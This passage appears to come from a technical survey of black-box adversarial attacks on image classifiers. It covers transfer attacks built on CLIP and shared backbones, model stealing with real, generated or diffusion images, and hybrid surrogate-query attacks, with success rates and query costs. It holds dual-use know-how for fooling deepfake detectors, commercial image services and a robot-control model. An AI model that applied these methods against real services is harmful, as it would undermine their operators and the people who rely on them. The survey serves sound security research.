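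Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, left CLIP unchanged and changed the attack. Their method, UnivIntruder, produces one perturbation meant to make the target classifier assign any image to a chosen class. The attacker needs the target's class names and a public image dataset, whose images need not belong to those classes.

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of public pictures, then rotate, shift, resize or flip them slightly and cover three random patches.
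2. Compute how CLIP's features for each picture have moved compared with the unaltered version.
3. Compute the direction from the name of the picture's real class to the name of the chosen class, and likewise to the name of each of the target's other classes.
4. Adjust the perturbation so that the movement of the picture's features points towards the chosen class and away from the others.

Using movements instead of the features themselves cancels out peculiarities of the public collection. If all its pictures are slightly blue, for example, the altered and unaltered versions share that tint, so the subtraction largely removes it.

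Xu and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers using pictures from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, after removing every class that those classifiers recognized. The target class was "hen". The table compares the attack's average targeted success with that of three earlier attacks, which the researchers ran on both CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Attack | ImageNet surrogate | CLIP surrogate |
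|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| FFT | 65.3% | 11.2% |
| CGNC, a generator | 66.9% | 28.2% |
| UnivIntruder | not tested | 69.7% |

The earlier attacks lost most of their success when they used CLIP as the surrogate. UnivIntruder with CLIP slightly outperformed all of them even when they used an ImageNet surrogate. Its success rate ranged from 40.8% against Swin transformers to 85.1% against MobileNets.

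The default limit on pixel changes was 32/255, four times the usual 8/255, and ten volunteers found most of the changes visible. Lowering the limit to 16/255 reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 71.1%. The main ImageNet results also cover only one target class.

Xu and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed. Without the random transformations, success against four families of ImageNet models fell to between 0.4% and 11.5%. Without the names of the other classes, it fell to between 14% and 25%. The second result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding about margins. An attack that only moves pictures towards "hen" may make them look like birds in general, while one that must also avoid "rooster" and "partridge" has to give them features that distinguish a hen.

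The list of class names doesn't have to be exact. Using loose paraphrases, such as "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", lowered the attack's success rate by at most five percentage points, and adding 1,000 irrelevant names made little difference. An attacker who can roughly guess what a service recognizes may therefore not need its official list. The same perturbations also fooled some commercial image search engines and chatbots.

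CLIP was much less useful for attacking a classifier of 83 celebrities' faces, because names alone gave it too little information about what those people look like. Replacing each name with a single photograph of the person worked better, and four photographs per person raised success above 90%. But these photographs came from the target's own training set, so the attacker still needed some of the data that the method was supposed to replace.

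### Targets built on a public backbone

A company may also build its classifier by downloading a large public pretrained network, called a backbone, and training a few new layers on top to recognize its own classes. If it leaves the backbone unchanged, an attacker who downloads the same one has most of the target model's weights. The attacker lacks only the weights of the added layers, which the company trained on its private pictures.

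In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attacker gains by also knowing how the company trained its classifier. They built 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and four datasets, training every weight in some and only the new layers in others. They attacked each classifier with surrogates that had the same backbone but could differ in other ways.

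The attacks were weakened most when the attacker didn't know whether the company had retrained the whole network. Not knowing the dataset came second, and not knowing the number of added layers mattered least. Retraining every weight made the target considerably harder to attack with these surrogates.

The researchers also tried an attack that uses nothing but the backbone B. It changes the picture to maximize

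1 − cos(B(x), B(x + δ))

This pushes the picture's features away from their original direction without using a label or any other picture. It did better than nearly all the attacks with trained surrogates. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that knowing the backbone's weights is worth at least as much as knowing everything else about how the company trained the model. However, both attackers in the experiment behind this conclusion used surrogates with the same backbone, so it shows only that the extra information adds little once the attacker has the backbone.

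They also report that the backbone attack beats Square Attack, a strong query attack, but they allowed Square Attack only ten queries per picture. That is slightly fewer than the median number it needed in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50.

Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, tested attacks in which the attacker knows the backbone but not the training set. Their targets were detectors that classify pictures as real or AI-generated, built by adding two layers to an unchanged backbone. Against a detector based on CLIP, Arakelyan and colleagues' attack succeeded on only 50% of pictures. Moving the features in any convenient direction evidently doesn't always change how the detector classifies a picture.

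Musso and colleagues therefore had the attacker train a few layers on their own collection of real and generated pictures, which gives the attack a direction to follow. The table shows how often the attack fooled the CLIP-based detector when pixel changes were limited to 8/255. Augmentation means the random crops, blurring and other changes developers make to training pictures.

| Attacker's backbone | Attacker's training pictures | Knows the augmentation | Success |
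|---|---|---|---|
| Same CLIP model | Same set | Yes | 100% |
| Same CLIP model | 200 from the same set | No | 96% |
| Same CLIP model | Different set | Yes | 85% |
| Same CLIP model | Different set | No | 70% |
| Swin | Same set | Yes | about 56% |
| DINOv2 | Same set | Yes | 31% |

The attacker lost 15 points by using a different training set and 44 or 69 by using the wrong backbone. For this kind of target, knowing the backbone helped the attacker more than having the private training data. The two training sets were somewhat similar, however, since both consisted of real photographs and pictures from a diffusion model. The attacker also knew that the target's only two classes were "real" and "fake".

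DINOv2, a backbone that learns from pictures without captions or labels, was the hardest to attack. Perturbations made on CLIP or Swin fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time. Even an attacker with all the model's weights succeeded on just 62% of pictures, so the attack may have been poorly suited to DINOv2.

An attacker also has to identify the exact version of the backbone. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked the final features of transformers and the attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the picture influences the others. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack reduced CLIP's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures to zero without labels.

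Transfer to other models was far weaker. Silva and colleagues used a transformer version of CLIP to make changes to pictures, then tested the changed pictures on three other models that match pictures with captions, including a convolutional version of CLIP. The right caption lost first place for only 2.4% to 6.4% of the pictures. The limit on the size of the changes may explain part of this, because the paper's main caption-matching tests allowed only 2/255.

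Similar evidence comes from robotics. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) used visible patches to disrupt OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Without an attack, the robot completed about 69% of its tasks. Patches made on the model OpenVLA was developed from reduced this to 33–41%. Patches made on a more distantly related model reduced it to 44–45%, and those made on a model with a different language component and image encoder worked little better than random patches.

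### Does broad pretraining remove the mismatch?

If the target and the surrogate share a pretrained backbone, the mismatch between their training data is smaller than it seems. The company's private images differ from the attacker's, but both models depend heavily on the data used to pretrain the backbone.

Shared pretraining can help even when the architectures differ. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. They attacked every detector with perturbations of at most 8/255 made on each of the others, and calculated how much sharing each property raised the success rate when the other properties were held constant.

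They did this for two attacks. AutoAttack combines several standard methods, and CW-EOT searches for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts and added noise.

| What surrogate and target share | Gain with AutoAttack | Gain with CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Final training set | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
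| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

With CW-EOT, which transferred better overall, sharing the pretraining helped about as much as sharing the final training set. An experiment that changes only the final training set can therefore leave a large overlap between the surrogate's and the target's training. The two kinds of pretraining also trained the models on different tasks, so the shared images may not explain all of the gain.

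Mamede and colleagues report that 64% of pictures could be made to fool the average target even when no surrogate shared its architecture or had its complete training set. But they allowed surrogates with the same pretraining as the target. They also counted a picture as a success if any of many attempts worked, and an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which one had. The result supports their warning that secrecy alone doesn't make a detector safe, but it is weaker evidence of what an attacker with entirely different data could do.

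UnivIntruder's ImageNet results are harder to interpret, because the targets were ordinary ImageNet classifiers that shared no weights with CLIP. Xu and colleagues removed the targets' classes from the public pictures they used to create the perturbation, but not from CLIP's training data. Their version of CLIP was trained on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned pictures from the web, so it must have learned from many pictures of hens, and possibly from some of the same files as the targets. Under Suya and colleagues' rule for downloaded models, this attacker has at least partial overlap with the targets' training data.

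This distinction may not matter to the attacker, who can download for free a model that someone else collected the data for and paid to train. If a service recognizes everyday things, a broadly trained model can make up for much of what the attacker doesn't know about its training set, at least under a generous perturbation limit. The results on celebrity faces suggest that this stops working when public data covers the service's subject poorly. The same could be true of medical scans or pictures of manufacturing defects, though none of these experiments included them.

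Testing whether broad training helps even without overlap would require training a model like CLIP on a collection without anything the target recognizes. None of these papers did this. The closest experiment is Inkawhich and colleagues' division of ImageNet, where the surrogates were trained without any pictures of the target's classes. At half of UnivIntruder's limit, the average targeted success for the most promising pairs was between 21% and 33%.

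## Surrogates trained on the target's own answers

Inkawhich and colleagues used the target's labels only to find out which of its classes matched the surrogate's. An attacker can also send the target a set of images, record the labels it returns, and train a surrogate to give the same labels. They then make adversarial examples on the surrogate, as in any transfer attack, and submit them to the target. Researchers call the training step model extraction or model stealing. Jalwana and colleagues did this on a small scale with blended photographs.

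A query attack needs new queries for every picture, whereas an attacker can use an extracted surrogate on any number of pictures without querying the target again. The target's answers also provide the labels that the attacker lacks. But the attacker still needs images to send, and some kinds of image work much better than others.

### Growing a training set from 100 digits

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gave the first practical demonstration of an attack on a remotely hosted neural network. The attacker sees only the labels the network returns and starts with a handful of images.

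1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task. For images, this could be any ordinary convolutional network.
3. Send the images to the target and record the labels.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each existing image, add the new ones to the set, and return to step 3.

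The rule for making new images uses the surrogate's gradient. If the target labelled image x as y, and F_y is the surrogate's score for that class, the new image is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x))

The step λ was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradients of all the class scores together form a matrix called the Jacobian, which gives Jacobian-based dataset augmentation its name. The method concentrates queries in the directions where the surrogate's output changes fastest, because a mistake there matters most. Papernot and colleagues also tried sending random noise, but the surrogates learned nothing useful from it.

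The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images lead to 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can extend only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, which reduces the total for ten rounds to 3,600. The attacker can also reverse the sign of λ every few rounds, which raised the surrogate's agreement with a neural network target after nine rounds from 78% to 89%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this keeps the new images within the permitted range of pixel values. A negative step may also help by moving an image towards the decision boundary, where labels are more informative.

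To test the attack, the researchers uploaded the MNIST digits to three companies' services, which automatically trained classifiers on them and kept the details hidden. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.2% of the adversarial examples made with a surrogate that started from 150 MNIST test images. The rate was 78.7% when the surrogate started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop's trackpad. Images from the same population as the target's training data therefore helped only a little, and some of that advantage may have come from having 50 more of them.

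The table shows the results for Amazon and Google with two kinds of surrogate. Logistic regression is a much simpler model that adds up weighted pixel values.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
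| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

These targets were easy to attack. The perturbation limit was 0.3, almost ten times 8/255, which leaves a black-and-white digit readable but would badly spoil a photograph. Amazon's classifier was also a logistic regression, and both companies' classifiers misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits.

In one experiment in the same paper, a surrogate was more useful than the target's own weights. Papernot and colleagues trained a classifier to resist changes of up to 0.15 and attacked it with changes of 0.3. A single-step attack succeeded on 10.1% of images when it used the classifier's own gradient and on 38.5% when it used an extracted surrogate's. The defence had made the target's gradient misleading close to its training images, but the surrogate's gradient was unaffected because the surrogate had learned only from labels. Training the classifier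 to resist changes of up to 0.3 reduced the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.3%.

### Which images to send

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and sorts the attacks by the data they use. "Original" images come from the same distribution as the target's training set. "Problem-domain" images show the same sort of thing but come from a different distribution. "Non-problem-domain" images are unrelated, and "data-free" attacks train the surrogate without any real images.

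The choice of images can matter a lot. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used several sources of images to extract a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. The last row of the table shows their own data-free attack, which used 20 million queries.

| Images sent to the target | Accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs with other classes | 93.5% |
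| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 66.6% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 37.2% |
| Images from a generator | about 88% |

An attacker with no pictures from the target's classes can therefore make an almost perfect copy, provided that the attacker's pictures are similar in kind to the target's. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of the same larger collection, so their pictures match in size, source and style. When Truong and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 pictures with house numbers or digits, accuracy fell as the share of house numbers or digits grew.

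How easily a classifier can be copied also depends on the difficulty of its task. For a classifier of house numbers, completely random inputs were enough to produce a surrogate with more than 84% accuracy. Random inputs had failed for Papernot and colleagues, but their attacker saw only labels.

Knockoff Nets, an attack from 2019, made unrelated photographs a standard choice of query. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the attacker as not knowing the target's training data, its purpose, or what its classes mean. The attacker sends a selection of ImageNet pictures, receives a confidence for every class, and trains a downloaded network to reproduce the confidences. A bird classifier has no correct label for a picture of a teapot, but its confidences still show which species' features it detects in the picture.

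The original targets recognized everyday objects, bird species, indoor scenes and signs of diabetes in eye scans, according to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021). Only the eye scans look very different from ImageNet images. The survey adds that the attack worked well when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's, provided both models were pretrained. The attacker then benefits from the shared pretraining as well as from the target's answers, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

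An attack called Knockoff Nets may still use images related to the target's training data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses Knockoff Nets, with an adaptive rule for choosing queries, as one of its two standard attacks. It trains the target on 60% of each dataset and gives the attacker a separate 20%, so the attacker's images come from the same population as the target's training data.

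### Images from a generator

An attacker can also train a generator network to make the queries. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes an early version called *DaST* (2020). Its generator is trained to produce images that the target spreads evenly over all its classes, and the surrogate learns from the target's answers to them. The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

DFME, the attack by Truong and colleagues, instead looks for images on which the surrogate is wrong. The generator G turns random noise z into an image. The surrogate S and the target V both classify the image, and L measures how far their answers differ. The two networks that the attacker controls have opposite goals:

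min over S, max over G, of E_z[L(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))]

The generator learns to increase the disagreement, and the surrogate learns to reduce it. Truong and colleagues measure the disagreement, L, by adding up the absolute differences between the target's and the surrogate's raw class scores, which they recover from the confidences. The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence has gradients that nearly vanish as the surrogate improves, so the generator stops learning.

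Training the surrogate takes one query per image. Training the generator takes more, because the attacker needs to know how the target's answer would change if the image changed. DFME estimates this with random patterns, as a score attack does, then uses the generator's known weights to calculate how to adjust those weights. This takes far fewer queries than directly estimating the effect of each of the generator's millions of weights, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. Even so, DFME used 2 million queries to reach 99% of the house-number classifier's accuracy and 20 million to reach 92% of the CIFAR-10 classifier's. MAZE, which appeared at about the same time, uses a similar contest and also needs millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023).

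Researchers use "data-free" loosely, sometimes for attacks that train their generator on existing images. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) points out that DFMS-HL, then the most accurate method, trained its generator on a prepared set of images showing random shapes on coloured backgrounds. Oliynyk and colleagues count an attack as data-free even if its generator trained on real photographs, as long as the surrogate never trained on any.

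### Why the generator drifts

Unlike an ordinary image generator, which learns to imitate a fixed collection of pictures, DFME's generator has a goal that shifts as the surrogate changes. Once the surrogate has learned to classify one kind of generated image as the target does, the generator starts producing another kind. The surrogate then trains on the new images and may forget what it learned from the old ones.

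Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, show how much this matters in an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with DisGUIDE, the best earlier method. The surrogate was 51.4% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% accurate after 8.8 million. An attacker without real images can't measure accuracy, so they can only stop at a good moment by luck. Someone who wants adversarial examples is slightly better off, because they have at least one picture to alter and can test different versions of the surrogate by submitting the altered pictures to the target.

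MetaDFME, the remedy proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps a slowly changing main generator and makes a temporary copy of it in each round.

1. Copy the main generator and train the copy for two steps. The aim is to produce images on which two surrogates disagree, spread evenly over the classes.
2. Move the main generator's weights part of the way towards the copy's: θ_new = θ + η(θ_copy − θ).
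3. Use the copy to make images, and send them to the target for labels.
4. Train both surrogates on these images and on a random selection from earlier rounds.

The main generator keeps only what is useful over many rounds, so the images change less abruptly. The stored images help the surrogates retain what they learned from earlier images. Using two surrogates, an idea taken from DisGUIDE, also reduces the number of queries. If their predictions for an image differ, at least one must differ from the target's, so the attacker can find useful images without querying the target.

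| Attack | Answers used | Queries | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Scores | 30 million | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| DisGUIDE | Labels | 10 million | 81.8% | 50.2% |
| MetaDFME | Labels | 10 million | 85.2% | 56.4% |
| The target itself | | | 95.6% | 77.3% |

During the last quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy was ±0.35 points with MetaDFME and ±0.73 with DisGUIDE. MetaDFME therefore reduces the drift, but on CIFAR-100 its surrogate is still much less accurate than the target.

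DFME did much worse here than in its original paper, despite having more queries. One reason may be the range of the pixel values. Nguyen and colleagues found that DisGUIDE's developers had rescaled the target's training images to match the generator's output, a step Nguyen and colleagues left out for every attack they tested. If DFME also depended on such a match, its original experiments relied on a little information about the target's data. This dependence would matter less for a real service that accepts ordinary image files.

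### What the queries cost

Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries, typically between 0.01 and 1 for each image in the target's training set. Attacks with real images are usually in this range, partly because the attacker runs out of images. Data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100 per training image. (DFME's attack on house numbers seems to be an exception, with 2 million queries against a standard training set of about 73,000 images.)

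Guo and colleagues gave the price of Google's service as $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that rate, 50,000 queries cost $75, 10 million cost $15,000 and 20 million cost $30,000. A provider is also more likely to notice 10 million noisy images. An attacker who can gather even roughly suitable photographs therefore has little reason not to use them.

The review also finds that researchers have studied problem-domain images the least, although these may be the most practical choice. Suya and colleagues found the same gap in the wider literature on attacks. Chen's 200,000 bird photographs are problem-domain images, and he could send a quarter of them to the target for $75.

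Most of this evidence concerns copying a classifier rather than fooling it. Oliynyk and colleagues left out papers that measured only whether adversarial examples transferred. They found that 12 papers that did report transfer used perturbation limits ranging from 0.01 to 0.9, so those success rates can't be compared. The targets are also mostly small. CIFAR-10 appears in 38 of the 47 papers and MNIST in 21.

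### Images from a diffusion model

In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the attacker's generator with a public one, Stable Diffusion. They prompted it with "a photo of a" followed by each class name, made 200,000 pictures per dataset, and trained a surrogate on them with the class names as labels. They then sent some of the pictures to the target, once each, and continued training the surrogate on the target's answers.

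The next table compares untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. Each method had 150,000 queries to train a surrogate, then used an iterative gradient attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Source of the surrogate | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 9.5% |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 10.8% |
| *DaST* | 11.9% |
| DFME | 19.5% |
| TEBA, a data-free attack from 2022 | 55.4% |
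| Diffusion model | 70.8% |

The comparison probably understates how well some of the older methods work. DFME needs scores and millions of queries, and it was given neither here. The figure for Knockoff Nets is also surprisingly low, given how well Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using unrelated photographs. But they used scores and measured accuracy.

In another untargeted test on CIFAR-10, increasing the budget from 10,000 to 200,000 queries raised the success rate from 68.8% to 99.3%. Shi and colleagues don't state whether the target returned labels or scores. Their other results at 150,000 queries are 70.8% with labels and 98.7% with scores, so the 99.3% suggests that the target returned scores. But the surrogate's accuracy suggests labels, because it was 84.2% after 10,000 queries in this test, while a surrogate trained on scores reached 88.8% after 5,000.

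With score access, all six of the attack's success rates on CIFAR-100 are exactly 1.00 percentage point higher than the corresponding rates on CIFAR-10, and the same is true of all six DFME rates. Separate experiments would almost never produce this pattern by chance, so some of these figures are probably wrong. The label-only results don't show this pattern, so 70.8% is the safer estimate of what the attack can do.

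The surrogate learned much of what it knew before it queried the target. It started at 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 200,000 queries added only seven points. On a set of ten kinds of bird from ImageNet, it reached 73.6% with 30 queries, about three per species. Thirty labels are too few to teach a network to recognize ten birds, so the surrogate must have learned them from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on captioned pictures from the web. When Shi and colleagues skipped the first stage of training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries fell from 81.8% to 47.9%, even though the queries were still diffusion images.

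As with CLIP, the attacker therefore relies on data that someone else collected, which probably included every class in these tests. The attack also needs the target's class names. Shi and colleagues did not test the attack on a subject that the web covers poorly, where Stable Diffusion would presumably produce less useful images.

### Copying accuracy and copying weaknesses

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish three measures of an extracted surrogate. Accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, including when the target is wrong. Transferability is the share of its adversarial examples that also fool the target. A thief who wants to sell a copy needs accuracy, while someone who wants to fool the target needs transferability.

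A simple example shows how far these can differ. Suppose that a two-class target computes w·x and chooses its class by the sign of the result. Suppose also that real photographs vary only in certain directions. Split w into a + b, where a lies in those directions and b is at right angles to them. A surrogate with weights a + c, where c is also at right angles to every photograph, gives the target's answer on all of them, so its fidelity is 100%. If b and c are at right angles to each other, the alignment between the two models' gradients is

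α = ‖a‖² / (√(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²) · √(‖a‖² + ‖c‖²))

If b and c are each three times as long as a, the alignment is only 0.1. The attacker could not detect this error with any number of ordinary photographs, because neither b nor c affects the target's or surrogate's answers for them, but could detect it with an image moved along the surrogate's gradient, which includes c. Real networks are more complicated, but the example suggests why it can be worth sending the target the slightly unnatural images made by the Jacobian rule.

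*D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against model stealing, notes that surrogates made for adversarial examples tend to be less accurate than other copies. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a surrogate's accuracy isn't strongly correlated with how well its adversarial examples transfer. In their test on German traffic signs, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60.1% accuracy transferred at least about as well as those from surrogates with 71.4%. But in their digit experiments, the correlation between accuracy and transfer works out to 0.88 across the nine surrogate architectures they tried, or 0.81 without the one that matched the target's architecture.

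Shi and colleagues also found both patterns. Attack success rose with accuracy as they added queries. During the first stage of training, however, success rose for about five passes through the generated pictures and then slowly fell while accuracy kept improving, so the most accurate copy may not be the best surrogate. They advise attackers to stop early. Learning the target's answers may improve both measures, whereas further training on generated pictures may make the copy behave in ways the target doesn't.

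Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, argue that a surrogate trained on few samples puts the decision boundaries in the wrong places. They train a generator to produce images close to the boundaries, then search its output for one that resembles the original picture but belongs to another class. They can't train this generator on the target directly, so they use an ordinary surrogate to locate the boundaries. Errors in that surrogate could therefore affect the generator.

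### A surrogate for one picture

When an attacker wants to alter a single picture, the surrogate only has to match the target on images close to that picture. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train such a surrogate in *Contract And Conquer* and correct it after every failed attempt.

1. Take 10,000 images, choose the 299 most similar to the picture, and send them to the target. Add the picture itself to make 300.
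2. Train a small surrogate on the answers.
3. Find an adversarial example for the surrogate within the perturbation limit, using the momentum attack.
4. Send it to the target. If it works, stop.
5. If it fails, add it to the training set with the target's answer. Restrict the next search to a smaller region around the failed example, and return to step 2.

The region shrinks so that the distance between successive adversarial examples is at most t times the previous distance, where t is at most 0.99. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that the attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds under three assumptions. The surrogate must give the same answer as the target on every training image, with confidence more than 2κ above that of the next class. Its gradients must stay below a bound B. The attack on the surrogate must find an adversarial example in every round, however small the region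 has become.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that the last attempt failed, so the target still gave the correct label. The retrained surrogate must now give that label too, with its lead of more than 2κ. Moving a distance r from the failed example changes each confidence by at most B·r, so the lead falls by at most 2B·r. Within a distance of κ/B, the surrogate's label therefore can't change. But by round j, the next example is at most t^(j−1)·ε away, where ε is the perturbation limit. Once

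t^(j−1) · ε < κ/B

the surrogate has no adversarial example left in the region, which contradicts the third assumption. The target must therefore have given a wrong label by then.

The guarantee depends mainly on the third assumption. If the target has no adversarial example within the limit, the attack can't find one, and the theorem remains true only because the search on the surrogate eventually fails. An attacker can check the assumption in each round but can't know in advance that it will hold. The guarantee also takes many queries to apply. With a budget of 500 queries, at most 200 rounds remain after the first 300 queries. At the slowest permitted rate, the distance shrinks over those rounds from 0.125 to about 0.017, or 4/255. The proof would then apply only to a surrogate whose labels provably stay the same under any change of that size to its training images, and ordinary networks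 rarely have this property.

The measured results are better evidence. Against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that returned only labels, the attack needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.153 with about 490 queries. HopSkipJump needed 0.361 with a similar number of queries, and GeoDA, another label-only attack, needed 0.180. All three succeeded on all 100 pictures, but this is weak evidence of their effectiveness when the changes are this large. The average of 0.153 is almost five times 8/255. It also exceeds the starting limit of 0.125 given in the paper, so the experiment must have allowed larger changes for some pictures.

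The 10,000 images in the first step came from a held-out part of the target's own dataset, which Suya and colleagues would count as complete overlap. The attacker sends the target only a few of them but needs the whole collection to find close matches. With images from elsewhere, the nearest 299 would resemble the picture less, and the first surrogate would probably be worse. Chistyakova and Pautov did not test how many extra rounds would make up for that.

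## Combining a mismatched surrogate with a limited number of queries

An adversarial example made on a mismatched surrogate often moves the target model towards a wrong label without changing its prediction. An attacker with an account at the service can then use queries to finish the attack, and the surrogate's usefulness is measured by how many queries it saves. *SoK*, the survey by Suya and colleagues, lists hybrid attacks with pretrained surrogates only under complete overlap with the target's training data, so most of the evidence about mismatched surrogates comes from side experiments in papers on other topics.

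### Ways to combine them

The simplest hybrid attack is a warm start. The attacker makes an adversarial example on the surrogate and sends it to the target. If it fails, they run an ordinary query attack starting from that image instead of the original, without using the surrogate again.

Other attacks use the surrogate at every step. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient at the current image and tests it on the target as one of many search directions. The attacker then weights that direction according to the target's response, which limits the harm from a poor surrogate.

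The attacker can also use the target's answers to correct the surrogate, as Chistyakova and Pautov did after every failed attempt. Retraining a network means adjusting millions of weights using perhaps a few hundred answers. An attacker with four surrogates can instead adjust only how much each one counts, which leaves four numbers to find, but this can't supply a feature that all four networks lack. Suya and colleagues found examples of both methods, again with surrogates whose training data matched the target's. Little is known about how many answers it takes to repair a mismatched surrogate.

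### What one surrogate direction is worth

With score access, it is possible to work out how many random queries a surrogate's gradient replaces. Let G be the target's gradient and p the surrogate's, both scaled to length one, so that p·G is the alignment α. The attacker tests p and q − 1 random patterns, all at right angles to p and to one another, and weights each direction by the response:

ĝ = (p·G) p + Σᵢ (uᵢ·G) uᵢ

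As with random patterns alone, the squared cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is the sum of the squared responses. The surrogate direction contributes α². By Pythagoras's theorem, the rest of G has a squared length of 1 − α², spread over the d − 1 remaining dimensions. Each random pattern therefore contributes (1 − α²)/(d − 1) on average, and the expected squared cosine is

α² + (1 − α²)(q − 1)/(d − 1)

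Random patterns alone give q/d, so the surrogate replaces about α²d queries in every estimate. The table gives the numbers for a 224 by 224 image, with d = 150,528 and q = 200.

| Alignment α | Cosine of the estimate | Random queries for the same cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 199 |
| 0.02 | 0.041 | about 260 |
| 0.05 | 0.062 | about 570 |
| 0.1 | 0.106 | about 1,700 |
| 0.2 | 0.203 | about 6,200 |

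Testing a useless surrogate wastes one query per estimate. A surrogate starts to help when α exceeds 1/√d, which is about 0.0026. The sign of α doesn't matter, because the attacker can tell from the response whether to add or subtract the direction. In a pure transfer attack, a surrogate whose gradient pointed the wrong way would make the image harder to misclassify.

Testing surrogates separately also protects the attacker from bad ones. Suppose that one of four surrogates has an alignment of 0.1, the other three have none, and all four gradients are at right angles. Averaging them gives a cosine of 0.05. Testing each one and weighting it by its response gives 0.1, but takes three more queries. Ma and colleagues point out that no other combination of the same directions lies closer to the true gradient than this weighted one.

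The derivation assumes that the lead changes linearly over the small trial step and that the service returns exact scores. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021), which analyses how fast such attacks progress, makes the same simplification and leaves the error from finite differences for later work. It also excludes non-convex problems, the kind that real classifiers present. Rounded scores would probably hurt the random patterns more than the surrogate. With an alignment of 0.1, the surrogate direction changes the lead about 39 times as much as a typical random pattern, so its effect is less likely to be lost in rounding.

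A more serious limitation is that the formula describes a single estimate, while a surrogate's errors can build up over many steps. If neither gradient changed between steps, the sum of 50 estimates from 200 random patterns each would have a cosine of 0.26 with the true gradient. Adding a surrogate direction with α = 0.1 to every estimate would reduce that cosine to 0.11, because the surrogate direction would dominate the sum. For steps of equal length, the hybrid attacker would lower the lead about three times as fast but would use up the perturbation limit much sooner. Real gradients change from step to step, so the effect should be weaker, but it still suggests that a poor surrogate is most useful early in an attack.

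### Measuring the surrogate with queries

P-RGF, the hybrid attack by Cheng and colleagues, first estimates α, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, and then decides how far to rely on the surrogate. The target's response to the surrogate's direction gives the numerator of the cosine, and the length of the target's gradient is the denominator. The attacker can estimate this length from a few random patterns, because the average squared response is the squared length divided by the input dimension d. With ten patterns, the typical error in the length is about 22%, which is small enough to distinguish an alignment of 0.1 from one of 0.01.

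Someone like Chen could train a surrogate on his 200,000 bird photographs but can't know in advance how well it matches the service. In an untargeted attack, the top-five scores he gets back show how far the original label leads the runner-up until the label changes, unless the service rounds them too coarsely. With about a dozen queries, he could judge whether the surrogate is worth using on a particular picture.

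P-RGF then builds its trial patterns from the surrogate's direction v and random directions rᵢ at right angles to it:

uᵢ = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · rᵢ

Every pattern follows the surrogate when λ is near 1, and the surrogate has almost no effect when λ is near 0. The attack sets λ based on the estimated α.

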